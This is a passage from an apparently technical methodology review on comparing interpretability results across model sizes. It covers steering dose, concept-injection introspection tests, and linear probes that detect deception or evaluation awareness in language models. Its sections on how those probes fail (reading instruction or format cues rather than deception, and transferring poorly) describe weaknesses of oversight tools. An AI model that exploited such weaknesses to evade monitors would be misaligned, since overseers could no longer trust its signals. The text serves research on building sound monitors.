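If no suitable suite exists, a researcher can measure similarly sized models from several developers to see how much the signal varies with design alone. On Carmichael's measure, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B score 0.313, 0.255 and 0.093, a spread of 0.22 among models of almost the same size. A rise of 0.1 between a small model from one developer and a large model from another would therefore not be evidence that size affects the signal.

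## Steering and concept injection at comparable strength

In steering and concept injection, unlike in probing, the researcher chooses how strong the intervention is. The same vector may overwhelm one model and barely affect another. An effect can therefore grow or shrink with model size simply because the intervention was relatively stronger or weaker in the larger model.

### Measuring the dose

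Suppose a researcher adds a vector of length 10 to the residual streams of two models. If a typical activation has a length, or norm, of 50 in one model and 500 in the other, the vector amounts to 20% of the activation in the first and 2% in the second. A more comparable measure of the dose at layer $\ell$ is

$$\text{dose} = \frac{|\alpha| \, \|v\|}{\text{average } \|h_\ell\|}$$

where $\alpha$ is the multiplier, $v$ is the steering vector, and the average covers activations without steering. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports a ratio of this kind beside the raw multiplier, because the scale of the residual stream changes with depth and architecture.

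According to *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), the residual norm grows with model size, so adding a vector of fixed length makes a smaller relative change in a larger model. This pattern doesn't hold across developers. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) found that the typical difference between a model's activations for different categories of clinical concept had a norm of 666.6 in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and 18.1 in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. A vector long enough to steer the Qwen model changed only 13 of 1,624 answers in the Gemma model, and a random vector changed 12. When the vector's length was matched to each model's own scale, 118 of Gemma's answers changed. The first result alone could be mistaken for evidence that the concept has no influence in Gemma.

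The residual norm is an imperfect measure for comparing steering strengths, partly because outlier dimensions inflate it. In the earlier example of a 4,096-dimensional activation with six outliers, the norm is about 117 with the outliers and 64 without them. A vector at 10% of the full norm is therefore about 18% of the norm of the ordinary dimensions, where it may have most of its effect. *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* avoids this problem by dividing by the difference between categories instead.

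Steering vectors added at the same relative strength can also have unequal effects, because later layers may amplify or dampen the change. A vector added 40% of the way through a 32-layer model passes through about 19 more layers, compared with 48 in an 80-layer model.

### Dose-response curves that cross

A researcher who tests one dose sees one point on each model's dose-response curve. Suppose steering changes the refusal rate by

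$$\text{effect} = E_{\max} \, \frac{D^2}{D^2 + D_{50}^2}$$

where $D$ is the dose, $E_{\max}$ is the largest possible effect and $D_{50}$ is the dose that produces half of it. In this invented example, the small model has a maximum of 30 percentage points and reaches half of it at a dose of 0.1. The large model has a maximum of 60 points and reaches half of it at 0.3.

| Dose | Effect, small model | Effect, large model |
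|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6 points | 2 points |
| 0.1 | 15 points | 6 points |
| 0.2 | 24 points | 18 points |
| 0.4 | 28 points | 38 points |
| 0.8 | 30 points | 53 points |

The curves cross at a dose of about 0.26. Researchers testing at 0.1 would conclude that steering weakens with size, and those testing at 0.8 would conclude that it strengthens, even though each group gave every model the same relative dose. Pharmacologists distinguish potency (the dose needed) from efficacy (the largest effect). *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) warns in its subtitle that one gain ratio can't identify both.

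Real curves can also turn downward as steering strength increases. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that steering too weakly fails to change a model's behaviour, while steering too strongly degrades its performance. If the large model becomes incoherent at a lower strength than the small one, testing both at the same high strength could make the large model look resistant to steering.

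### Refusal steering in Llama 2

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* that steering became less effective as model size increased from 7 to 13 to 70 billion parameters. For each layer, they averaged the differences between activations for refusing and complying answers, then rescaled the resulting vector to the average length of the individual differences. They added this vector to the activations at every token position, or subtracted it from them, one layer at a time, and recorded the largest change in how often the model chose the refusing answer.

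This scaling adapts the vector to each model's own contrast between refusing and complying, which is better than using one fixed length. But the contrast may be a different fraction of the residual norm at each size, and the study tested only one multiplier, leaving larger ones to future work. The decline could therefore mean that larger models need a larger multiplier, rather than that steering has a lower maximum effect on them. The search over layers is unlikely to explain the decline, since it favours the largest model, which has the most layers.

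The researchers fitted their results with

$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

where $x$ is the number of parameters in billions and $y$ is the peak effect. The formula gives 0.208, 0.091 and 0.081 for the three models, so 92% of the decline occurs between 7 and 13 billion parameters. A curve with three adjustable constants can pass through practically any three steadily falling values, so the fit is no evidence for an exponential law. It also has absurd consequences. If $y$ is a change in probability, as the method implies, the formula gives an impossible change of more than 1 for any model below about 2.3 billion parameters. A fourth model size would have provided a test.

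Each model's starting refusal rate also limits how much that rate can change. The next table shows the effect of the same push, one unit of log-odds ($\log\frac{p}{1-p}$), on three hypothetical models.

| Refusal rate without steering | After a push towards refusal | After an equal push away |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% (+23 points) | 27% (−23 points) |
| 90% | 96% (+6 points) | 77% (−13 points) |
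| 98% | 99.3% (+1.3 points) | 94.7% (−3.3 points) |

If larger Llama 2 models refuse more often to begin with, this alone would make the effect shrink with size. It would also make steering away from refusal work better than steering towards it, as Ali and colleagues found at all three sizes. They attribute that asymmetry to post-training, which they say leaves the models more "space" to move away from refusal, but they suggest that the effect declines with size because the extra computation in larger models drowns out the vector. The text of the paper gives changes in refusal rates but not starting rates, so readers can't tell whether this explanation is right or larger models simply have less room to refuse more often. Reporting the change in log-odds would help distinguish the two.

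### Anthropic's concept-injection protocol

Concept injection has the same dose problem, and its score depends on what a model says about itself. Lindsey tested nine production Claude models as follows:

1. Ask the model to "Tell me about" a word and record its activations just before it answers. Subtract the average for other words to get the concept vector.
2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject thoughts into it, and ask whether it detects one.
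3. On injection trials, add the vector at one layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer. On control trials, add nothing.
4. Count a success if the answer is coherent, claims a detection, names the right concept, and claims the detection before mentioning the concept. A language model does the judging.

The net score is the success rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is the share of control trials in which the model claims to detect something. Lindsey used the best layer and strength for each model. This accounts for differences in effective injection strength between models, but picking the best of many settings can inflate the score.

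None of the production models gave a false alarm in 100 control trials. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the two most capable models, had the highest net scores, but among the other models the score didn't track capability closely. Variants with post-training designed to minimise refusals sometimes had many false alarms, though three of them still had clearly more successes than false alarms. No base model (one without post-training) had a net score above zero. The results therefore don't support a steady increase with capability. They also don't show how the ability depends on parameter count, which Anthropic doesn't publish.

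### Sensitivity and willingness to say "yes"

The net score subtracts the false alarm rate from the success rate, but a success requires naming the right concept, while a false alarm requires only claiming a detection. A model that always claims a detection and always names the wrong concept therefore scores −100 points, while one that always says "no" scores 0, although neither can tell trials with an injection from trials without one.

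Even with identical requirements, the difference depends on how readily a model says "yes". Signal detection theory separates this willingness from sensitivity, the ability to tell the two kinds of trial apart:

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

Here $H$ is the detection rate, $F$ is the false-alarm rate and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A cautious model with $d' = 1$ and 1% false alarms detects 9% of injections, for a net score of 8 points. A less cautious model with the same $d'$ and 30% false alarms detects 68%, for a net score of 38. A plot of net scores would show almost fivefold growth even though sensitivity had not changed.

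*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports one of the largest improvements. Removing the direction associated with refusal from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The paper concludes that refusal training hides much of the model's ability. But an observed false-alarm rate of 0% doesn't determine $d'$. If the true rate was 0.1% before the change, $d'$ went from 1.85 to 1.81, so the model only became more willing to report a detection. If it was 1%, $d'$ rose from 1.09 to 1.81. Only many more control trials could distinguish these cases.

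### Two accounts of the Qwen 2.5 family

On a personal site, ostegm reports a rise with size in Qwen 2.5 models, based on 24,600 trials with four concepts.

| Parameters | Successful injection trials | Failed control trials | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 21.5% | 56.2% | −34.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 26.1% | 38.9% | −12.8 |
| 3 billion | 33.9% | 5.5% | +28.4 |
| 7 billion | 39.8% | 8.5% | +31.3 |
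| 14 billion | 42.4% | 1.4% | +41.1 |
| 32 billion | 15.9% | 64.6% | −48.8 |

The net score rises by 76 points between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters, and about 55 of those points come from fewer failed control trials. The smallest model often described strange experiences when nothing had been injected. Larger models made fewer of these unfounded claims, which accounts for much of the trend.

Refusals also distort the scores. Ostegm's scoring counted an answer such as "As an AI, I don't experience thoughts" as a failure on both control and injection trials. The 32-billion-parameter model refused on 65% of control trials but only 23% of injection trials. Without refusals, its net score is +20.0, still below that of the 14-billion-parameter model. Excluding refusals also raises the average injection strength of the remaining trials, because the 32-billion-parameter model refused 58.4% of the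 time at a strength of 1.5 and never at 8. A coding variant of the same size never refused and scored +58.5. The claim that the ability keeps growing up to 32 billion parameters relies on that variant, which differs in post-training.

Another personal-site post, bamdad's *Same size, different mind*, reports almost no such ability in the same model family. Its first experiment produced no correct identifications in 216 trials at any size. The controls looked normal, but the injected vector had barely changed the model's next-token probabilities. The injection strength came from a study of coherent steering and was about 4 to 18 times weaker than Lindsey's.

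After bamdad raised the injection strength to twice the concept vector's length, the six chat models still never named the right concept. From smallest to largest, they claimed to detect something on 13%, 2%, 18%, 31%, 2% and 47% of injection trials, and on no control trials. The apparent trend depends on which models are compared, since the rate rises from 13% to 47% between the smallest and largest but falls from 31% to 2% between the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models. The 32-billion-parameter coding model named the right concept in 5 of 216 trials, but a 5-to-0 split between it and the chat model of the same size would occur about 6% of the time even if the two were equally able.

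The two sites used different questions, concepts, doses and judges. Their results together show that a trend within one model family can depend on the protocol, but neither set of results provides a reliable estimate of the trend.

### Prompts that reverse the comparison

Changing the prompt can reverse which model looks more able. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected a concept into an earlier part of a conversation and stopped the injection before asking about it. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on injection trials and accuracy on control trials, where chance is 50%. Some prompts included a document arguing that language models can introspect.

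| Model | No document | With document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder, 32 billion | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72 billion | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 75.2% | 37.9% |

The Llama model scores 25 points higher than the smaller Qwen model without the document and 32 points lower with it. Between the two Qwen models, the score appears to grow with size by 5 or 19 points, depending on the prompt. Those two models also differ in post-training, and the larger models had fewer repetitions.

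### Unrelated questions and wrong names

Injection can also push a model towards answering "yes" to unrelated factual questions, as it did in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model described earlier. To avoid this bias, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (*Detecting the Disturbance*, 2025) asked that model which of ten sentences had received the injection. It chose correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance, but only for injections in early layers. The model therefore had some access to the injection that the yes/no question couldn't show.

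Easy factual questions can miss a bias in yes-or-no answers that appears mainly on confusing questions. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiments, injection changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with obvious answers, but by up to 25.8 points on confusing ones, such as whether snakes have eyelids. The largest change on the introspection question was 39.1 points, but under some prompts the probability changed more on the confusing questions. A larger model may find different questions confusing, so using the same control questions at every size doesn't guarantee an equally strict test.

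Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, worded their control questions more like the injection prompt. They tested a 235-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model at strengths of 3.5 to 6 and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model mainly at 7 to 10, because Qwen responded at lower strengths. At one layer and strength, injection led Qwen to claim on 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and to say "yes" on 16.3% of trials when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Qwen claimed to detect an injection more often than it made either of these claims. At many other layers, it was as likely to claim that another model had received an injection as that it had itself.

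Both models often detected an injected concept without identifying it. Qwen's best detection rate at any layer was 53.9%, but its best rate of correct identification was 13.9%, and "apple" made up 74.8% of its wrong guesses. The researchers conclude that the models detect an anomaly but don't have direct access to its content. A score that requires the model to name the concept therefore combines detection and identification, which may change with size at different rates.

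Prompts alone can also lead models to report an injection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) used prompts to make models obsessed with a concept, without intervening on their activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B often labelled these prompts as injections, although they had few false alarms on ordinary control trials. Their success at detecting injections therefore shows that they are sensitive to something unusual, but not that they have specific knowledge of their own activations.

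### Eight open models against sham trials

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, August 2026) reported that none of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters beat a sham control. A sham trial has the same prompt and questions as an intervention trial, but the researcher changes nothing inside the model. Mistral 7B claimed a change on 94.9% of intervention trials and 89.5% of sham trials, while Qwen 2.5 7B never claimed one on either. Counting only claims on intervention trials would put these models at opposite extremes, although neither could reliably distinguish the two kinds of trial.

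The test could have detected a real ability to report such changes, since a copy of the Qwen model that Ferrara trained to report them classified 100 intervention trials and 100 sham trials without error. Linear probes also detected the interventions from the original models' activations, with 95.8% accuracy for Qwen and 75.0% for Mistral. Qwen's average stated confidence fell from 0.858 on sham trials to 0.620 after an intervention, although its answer stayed the same.

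The evidence is much stronger for some models than for others. The most precise result, an AUROC of about 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of trials, comes only from Qwen 7B and Mistral 7B. The comparison of all eight models had between 10 and 94 usable pairs per model, too few to rule out a modest ability in any of them. Its interventions were also at layer 16 in every model, which is two-thirds of the way through the smallest model but one-third through the largest.

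Ferrara's result doesn't contradict the positive studies, because he zeroed, scaled, replaced or added noise to activations rather than injecting concept vectors. Several of the positive results with 0% false alarms come from models with at least 27 billion parameters. Comparing them with Ferrara's result can't establish a size threshold, because the studies also differ in intervention, dose and prompt.

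### Controls at every model size

A 0% false-alarm rate means more when it comes from more sham trials. Lederman and Mahowald saw no false alarms in 30 trials with Qwen and none in 50 with Llama, so the upper 95% confidence limits on the false-alarm rate are 9.5% and 5.8%. For Lindsey's 100 trials per model, the limit is 3%. These limits are low enough to make a high detection rate convincing, but too high to compare small differences in sensitivity between model sizes.

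Injecting random directions tests whether a model responds to the concept or to any disturbance. Researchers usually match the random vector to the concept vector by length, but Ferrara points out that a random direction of equal length tends to disturb the model less. In Lindsey's experiments, Opus 4.1 detected no random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then it detected 9 in 100, whereas concept vectors worked best at strengths 2 and 4. A fairer control is to lengthen the random vector until it changes the next-token probabilities as much as the real intervention does. Ferrara matched this change closely for Qwen 7B (0.231 against 0.234) but overshot by about 40% for Mistral, and he matched only length for the other six models.

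To compare model sizes, a researcher can combine these controls with a dose sweep:

1. At each size, test a range of doses from no measurable change to incoherent output. Express them relative to the residual norm and also record the change in next-token probabilities.
2. At every dose, run the intervention, an impact-matched random direction and unrelated yes/no questions. Include some questions about unusual experiences and some that the model finds confusing. Run the sham trials with the same prompts.
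3. Plot detections, false alarms, correct names, refusals and incoherent answers separately.
4. Compare the full curves. If the study needs one dose per model, choose it by a rule that doesn't use the detection score, such as the highest dose that keeps 95% of answers coherent.

The fourth step avoids the error of using one arbitrary strength for every model and the bias of picking each model's most successful setting. If the order of the models still changes with strength, the study should report where the curves cross rather than claim that the signal grows or declines with model size.

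## Whether the probe reads the same property at every size

Two studies reached different results on how large a model must be before a linear probe can detect deception in it. Boxo and colleagues' probes were near chance in a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, while Kumar's were near-perfect in a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion. The researchers tested different models, but they also used "deceptive" to mean different things, which probably matters more.

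A probe learns whatever separates the examples with one label from those with the other. The researcher chooses the labels but not which difference the probe uses. If that difference depends on how well a model has learned the subject, follows instructions or encodes the format of a prompt, the same dataset can test for different properties in models of different sizes.

### Two meanings of "deceptive"

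| | Boxo and colleagues | Kumar |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek versions of it, 1.5 to 14 billion | Gemma 3, 1 to 27 billion |
| Task | Argue for an assigned answer to an exam question | Answer a factual question |
| What makes an example deceptive | The assigned answer is wrong | The system prompt asks for a false answer |
| What the probe could use | Whether the model knows the answer is wrong | Which instruction the model received |

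Boxo and colleagues used the same instructions for both classes and varied only the assigned answer. A model that can't identify the right answer will probably process the two kinds of argument similarly. Probe accuracy could rise with size because larger models answer more of the questions correctly, even if deception is no easier to detect in them. A researcher could test this by scoring each probe only on questions that the model answers correctly when asked directly.

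In Kumar's main dataset of 1,000 question pairs, a probe can succeed by detecting the difference in instructions, which a 1-billion-parameter model can represent whether or not it can answer the question. Testing both model families on both datasets would show how much of the disagreement comes from the labels and how much from the models.

### How a shortcut can create growth

Suppose the activations contain a property and an unrelated cue, and both differ between the two classes in the training data. The class means are $\delta_p$ standard deviations apart on the property and $\delta_c$ on the cue. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the best linear probe weights each in proportion to its separation. Its total separation on similar data is

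$$\delta_{\text{train}} = \sqrt{\delta_p^2 + \delta_c^2}$$

On new data where the cue no longer differs between the classes, the same probe's separation falls to

$$\delta_{\text{new}} = \frac{\delta_p^2}{\sqrt{\delta_p^2 + \delta_c^2}}$$

If the cue points the other way in the new data, the numerator becomes $\delta_p^2 - \delta_c^2$. In the next table, the property's separation is 1 in both models, while the cue's is 0.5 in the small model and 3 in the large one.

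| Test data | AUROC, small model | AUROC, large model |
|---|---|---|
| Cue as in training | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Cue uninformative | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Cue reversed | 0.68 | 0.04 |

The same pair of probes shows growth on one test set and decline on the other two, although the property is equally strong in both models.

The most prominent distinction in a model's activations on a dataset can also change with model size. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) took true and false statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, and plotted Llama 2's activations along the two directions in which they varied most. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger" and "smaller".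 In the 70-billion-parameter model, the same direction separated true from false for both kinds of statement.

A researcher who trains a probe only on "larger than" statements may therefore find a shortcut in one model and something closer to truth in another. Training on both kinds of statement helps because a cue that reverses between them no longer predicts the label. Marks and Tegmark found that this improved accuracy on other datasets, and that probes generalised better in larger models. This is some evidence that the growth is real, since larger Llama 2 models seem to represent truth in a form that applies to more topics and sentence structures.

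### What Kumar's probes detected

Kumar could check whether his probes detected lying itself, because between 29% and 41% of the responses to the deceptive instruction still contained the correct answer. At 4 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.998 for examples with a successful lie and 0.999 for those with a correct answer. At 27 billion, the scores were 1.000 and 0.998.

The probe's confidence was therefore just as high when the model had told the truth. Kumar concludes that the probe detects the deceptive prompt, though he allows that it might detect an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out. Two other results favour the prompt as the simpler explanation. Many of the correct answers were to multiple-choice questions, where the model often just picked the right option. AUROC also exceeded 0.98 within the first 15–20% of layers at every size. Kumar excluded the first 30%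 of layers when choosing the best one, to avoid reading the system prompt, but the residual stream can carry the same information into later layers.

His definition of a successful lie may also change meaning with size. He counted a response as a lie if it didn't contain the reference answer. The smallest model lied most often by this rule, in 71.2% of cases, compared with 59.2% to 65.7% for the others. That may be because it knew fewer answers, since honest mistakes also count as lies. This doesn't undermine the check above, which relies on the responses that contain the correct answer, but it would distort any comparison of how well the models lie.

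The choice of instruction also matters in models of other sizes and families. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, varying the pair of honest and deceptive prompts, the training facts, the tokens and the layer. The prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, and the layer explained 2.7%. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the prompt pair explained 71.0%. On one set of lies told under pressure, the Gemma probe trained with the standard prompt pair had an AUROC of 0.374, while one trained with a pair written for that kind of lie had an AUROC of 0.697. A trend measured with one prompt pair may therefore not hold for another, so a study of size should repeat the measurement with several.

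### Robustness that fell with size, then recovered

Kumar next tested whether the probes would still work, without retraining, when the style of the responses changed. He added an instruction to answer in one of eight styles, including pirate, poetic and sarcastic, and collected 200 honest and 200 deceptive responses per style at each model size.

| Model size | No added style | Mean over eight styles |
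|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.000 | 0.652 |
| 4 billion | 1.000 | 0.759 |
| 12 billion | 1.000 | 0.609 |
| 27 billion | 0.993 | 0.485 |

Robustness falls steadily to chance from 4 billion parameters upwards. Kumar attributes this to the probes having learned surface cues, which disappear as larger models follow the style instruction more faithfully. If so, the test is harder for probes on larger models, because a 1-billion-parameter model that barely sounds like a pirate leaves more of those cues in place. Rating how well the responses at each size matched the requested style would test this.

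Kumar then retrained probes at 4 and 27 billion parameters with four of the styles added to the training data, and tested them on the other four. The mean AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.979 at 4 billion and 0.983 at 27 billion. He concludes that the decline with size was entirely an artefact of narrow training data. His results support calling it an artefact, but the second experiment also included probes trained without the added styles, and their scores point mainly to a different cause. The next table compares scores on the same four unseen styles.

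| Probe | 4 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, no styles in training | 0.778 | 0.485 |
| Second experiment, no styles in training | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Second experiment, four other styles in training | 0.979 | 0.983 |

At 27 billion parameters, the score had already risen by 0.436 before any styles were added to the training data, and adding them raised it by only another 0.062. Kumar attributes the earlier rise to using layer 34 instead of layer 27. That doesn't explain why the 4-billion-parameter model's score also rose. But if it is right for the larger model, two layers that both scored above 0.996 on ordinary data differed greatly in robustness, and choosing a layer by its ordinary score could not reveal that difference.

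The recovery also doesn't show that the new probes detect deception. The restyled training data still contained an instruction to give a false answer, so a probe could have learned to recognise that instruction in any style, as Kumar acknowledges.

### Test prompts and exam formatting

Evaluation-awareness probes have a similar weakness, because test prompts often look like exam questions and ordinary prompts look like chat. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated a prompt's purpose from its format by comparing all four combinations. The test prompts were benchmark questions and, for the chat format, opening lines from a dialogue benchmark. The ordinary prompts were real user prompts, along with versions of suitable ones that another language model had rewritten as benchmark questions. The table shows how often probes at layer 24 of an 8-billion-parameter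 Llama 3.1 model classified each kind of prompt as a test.

| Prompts | Probe trained on the usual contrast | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Opening lines from the dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User prompts rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Probes are usually trained to distinguish benchmark questions from user prompts. One such probe flagged 94.5% of user prompts that had been rewritten in the layout of benchmark questions. Length can't explain this, because Devbunova had matched the two training sets for length. Rewriting user prompts in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so the probe was evidently responding to layout.

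When Devbunova trained the probe on all four kinds of prompt, so that format no longer predicted the label, the false-alarm rate fell to 7.2%. She interprets this as the probe learning the real context, but that is less certain because each kind of prompt came from its own source, and the test examples came from the same sources as the training examples. The opening line of an everyday dialogue contains little to suggest a test, so a probe that flags every one has probably learned to recognise the source. The new probe also classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, as ordinary use.

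Devbunova showed that format can drive an evaluation-awareness probe, but she tested only one model, so her study doesn't show whether format's influence grows with size. The trend that Chaudhary and colleagues reported might come from larger models encoding format more distinctly. Testing this would require a crossed design at several model sizes.

### Crossed designs

A crossed design makes it possible to track the two effects separately. Let $r$ be the share of prompts that the probe flags, with subscripts for benchmark ($B$) or casual ($C$) format and for test ($T$) or user ($U$) context. Then

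$$\text{context} = \frac{(r_{BT} - r_{BU}) + (r_{CT} - r_{CU})}{2}, \qquad \text{format} = \frac{(r_{BT} - r_{CT}) + (r_{BU} - r_{CU})}{2}$$

Devbunova's usual probe has a context effect of about 2 percentage points and a format effect of about 97. For the probe trained on all four kinds, the context effect is about 96 points and the format effect is about 3. A researcher can train the same probe at each model size and plot both effects. Only a rise in the context effect supports a claim of growing evaluation awareness. Average probe scores, in standard deviations, are better for this than flag rates, which can't exceed 100%. The test prompts should come from sources that weren't used to train the probe.

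For deception, the design would pair both honest and dishonest instructions with both true and false answers. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) built part of this design in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They paired true and false statements with an instruction to be dishonest, so the true statements went against the instruction. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model they tested, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements did little better than chance at identifying which responses went against the instruction.

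### Text-only and embedding-layer probes

Researchers need to run a text-only classifier at every size, because each model writes its own responses and the cues in them may change with size. Kumar used word counts, which can miss cues that depend on word order or context, so classifying the text with a fixed language model is a stricter test. Researchers can instead give every model the same responses to process, as Natarajan and colleagues did when training their probes. The text then can't become more revealing with size, but the models no longer produce the deception themselves.

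Another check is to train a probe on the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before any layer has processed them. In a personal blog post, *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) did this with the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model. A probe trained to distinguish positive from negative adjectives was 100% accurate on the embeddings, even though the test adjectives didn't appear in the probe's training data. Similar words have similar embeddings, so the probe could classify the adjectives without any computation by the model's layers.

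Leung then combined the adjectives with negation, so that "not terrible" counted as positive and "not wonderful" as negative. Neither the adjective nor the negation alone predicts this label. Accuracy was 50% on the embeddings and reached 100% by layer 8. If a signal is equally strong in the embeddings and the later layers, its growth with size may reflect only differences in the embeddings.

This control needs care when a probe reads only the last token, as Kumar's did. The embedding of that token contains no information about the rest of the text, so a probe trained on it may fail even when the other words reveal the label. Averaging the embeddings of all the tokens, as Leung did with his activations, gives a fairer test.

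### Transfer to new data at every size

A probe that has learned a general property should work on a dataset with different shortcuts. Kumar tested this at all four sizes on two further datasets of 2,000 examples each. One contained role-play that required deception, and the other contained answers that contradicted the model's estimated beliefs.

| Training data → test data | 1 billion | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
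|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies → role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Instructed lies → contradicted beliefs | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play → instructed lies | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play → contradicted beliefs | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs → instructed lies | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
| Contradicted beliefs → role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

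On their own datasets, all these probes scored at least 0.98 at every size. But on contradicted beliefs, the probe for instructed lies usually ranks deceptive answers above honest ones only at 12 billion parameters. At 27 billion it scores 0.147, so it usually ranks the honest answers as more deceptive. Kumar concludes that kinds of deception become more distinct as models grow. From the smallest model to the largest, the six scores average 0.53, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.42, so the evidence for this is a drop at the largest size rather than a steady trend.

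Poor transfer doesn't prove that a general property is absent. Ying and colleagues found that many probes trained on one dataset failed on others, but a probe trained on all their datasets together worked well on each. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) improved transfer in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by restricting the probe to a few of the main directions in its training activations. The directions the original probe weighted most heavily seemed to encode surface features of its training data. A difference in transfer between model sizes may therefore reflect which directions the probe happened to use.

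Post-training can affect transfer more than size does. When Ying and colleagues applied truth probes to sycophantic lies, the AUROC was 0.74 in both the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama base models. In the chat versions it was 0.59 and 0.62. Comparing a small base model with a large chat model would have suggested a decline with size.

### Causal tests

If a model uses the property that a probe detects, changing the activations along the probe's direction should predictably change the model's behaviour. Marks and Tegmark tested this by shifting Llama 2's activations for false statements towards those for true ones, then asking the model whether the statements were true. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model became as confident in the false statements as in true ones.

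| How they found the direction | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on true and false statements about cities | 0.13 | 0.55 |
| Difference of means on the same statements | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Difference of means on likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.68 |

The effect quadruples with size for one kind of probe and falls by a quarter for the other, although both used the same training data. The control in the last row, a direction based only on how predictable a text is, worked about as well as the truth directions, probably because true statements in this test were also much more predictable. When Marks and Tegmark tried to make true statements seem false, the difference-of-means truth direction had effects of 0.90 and 0.89, compared with 0.54 and 0.27 for the predictability direction. This is better evidence that the model uses something more specific than predictability.

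A causal effect also doesn't guarantee that the probe's score is informative in normal use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built evaluation-awareness directions from 16 pairs of short prompts that described the model as talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. In six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters, the best layer separated real user prompts from benchmark prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. The models they steered towards the evaluator side mentioned being tested more often. On a scale from 0 to 3, the largest increase was about 0.7 for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model and 0.2 for the 32-billion-parameter one. But without steering, the probe's score hardly predicted which prompts led a model to mention being tested. The correlation was below 0.19 in all six models, and in four of them a random direction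 did at least as well.

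## How many sizes, seeds and families a trend needs

A probe gives only one score per model, even if it measures the same property at every size. A researcher can test two models on 100,000 prompts and show with near certainty that their scores differ, but only for those two models. A claim about size also covers models that nobody has measured, so the relevant sample size is the number of models, and adding prompts can't make up for testing too few.

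### Models as the sample

If size had no effect and the order of the scores were random, the larger of two models would still score higher half the time. With three models, the scores would rise with each increase in size one time in six, and with five models, one time in 120. These chances double if the researcher would also have reported a steady fall as a trend.

Requiring perfect order is a strict test, because a little noise can swap two neighbouring models. It also doesn't show how large the growth is, whereas a fitted slope does. The next table gives the slope's margin of error for models spaced evenly in log size over a hundredfold range. The table assumes that individual models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.05 AUROC.

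| Sizes tested | Chance of perfect rising order | 95% margin on the slope, per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 | can't be estimated |
| 3 | 1 in 6 | ±0.45 |
| 4 | 1 in 24 | ±0.14 |
| 5 | 1 in 120 | ±0.10 |
| 6 | 1 in 720 | ±0.08 |
| 10 | 1 in 3.6 million | ±0.06 |

With three sizes, the margin of error is almost as wide as the range from guessing to perfect separation. Most of the narrowing comes from adding a fourth and fifth size.

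The scatter around a trend has several sources. For two models with one training run each, the standard error of the growth is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{growth}} = \sqrt{2\left(\sigma_{\text{design}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{seed}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{test}}^2\right)}$$

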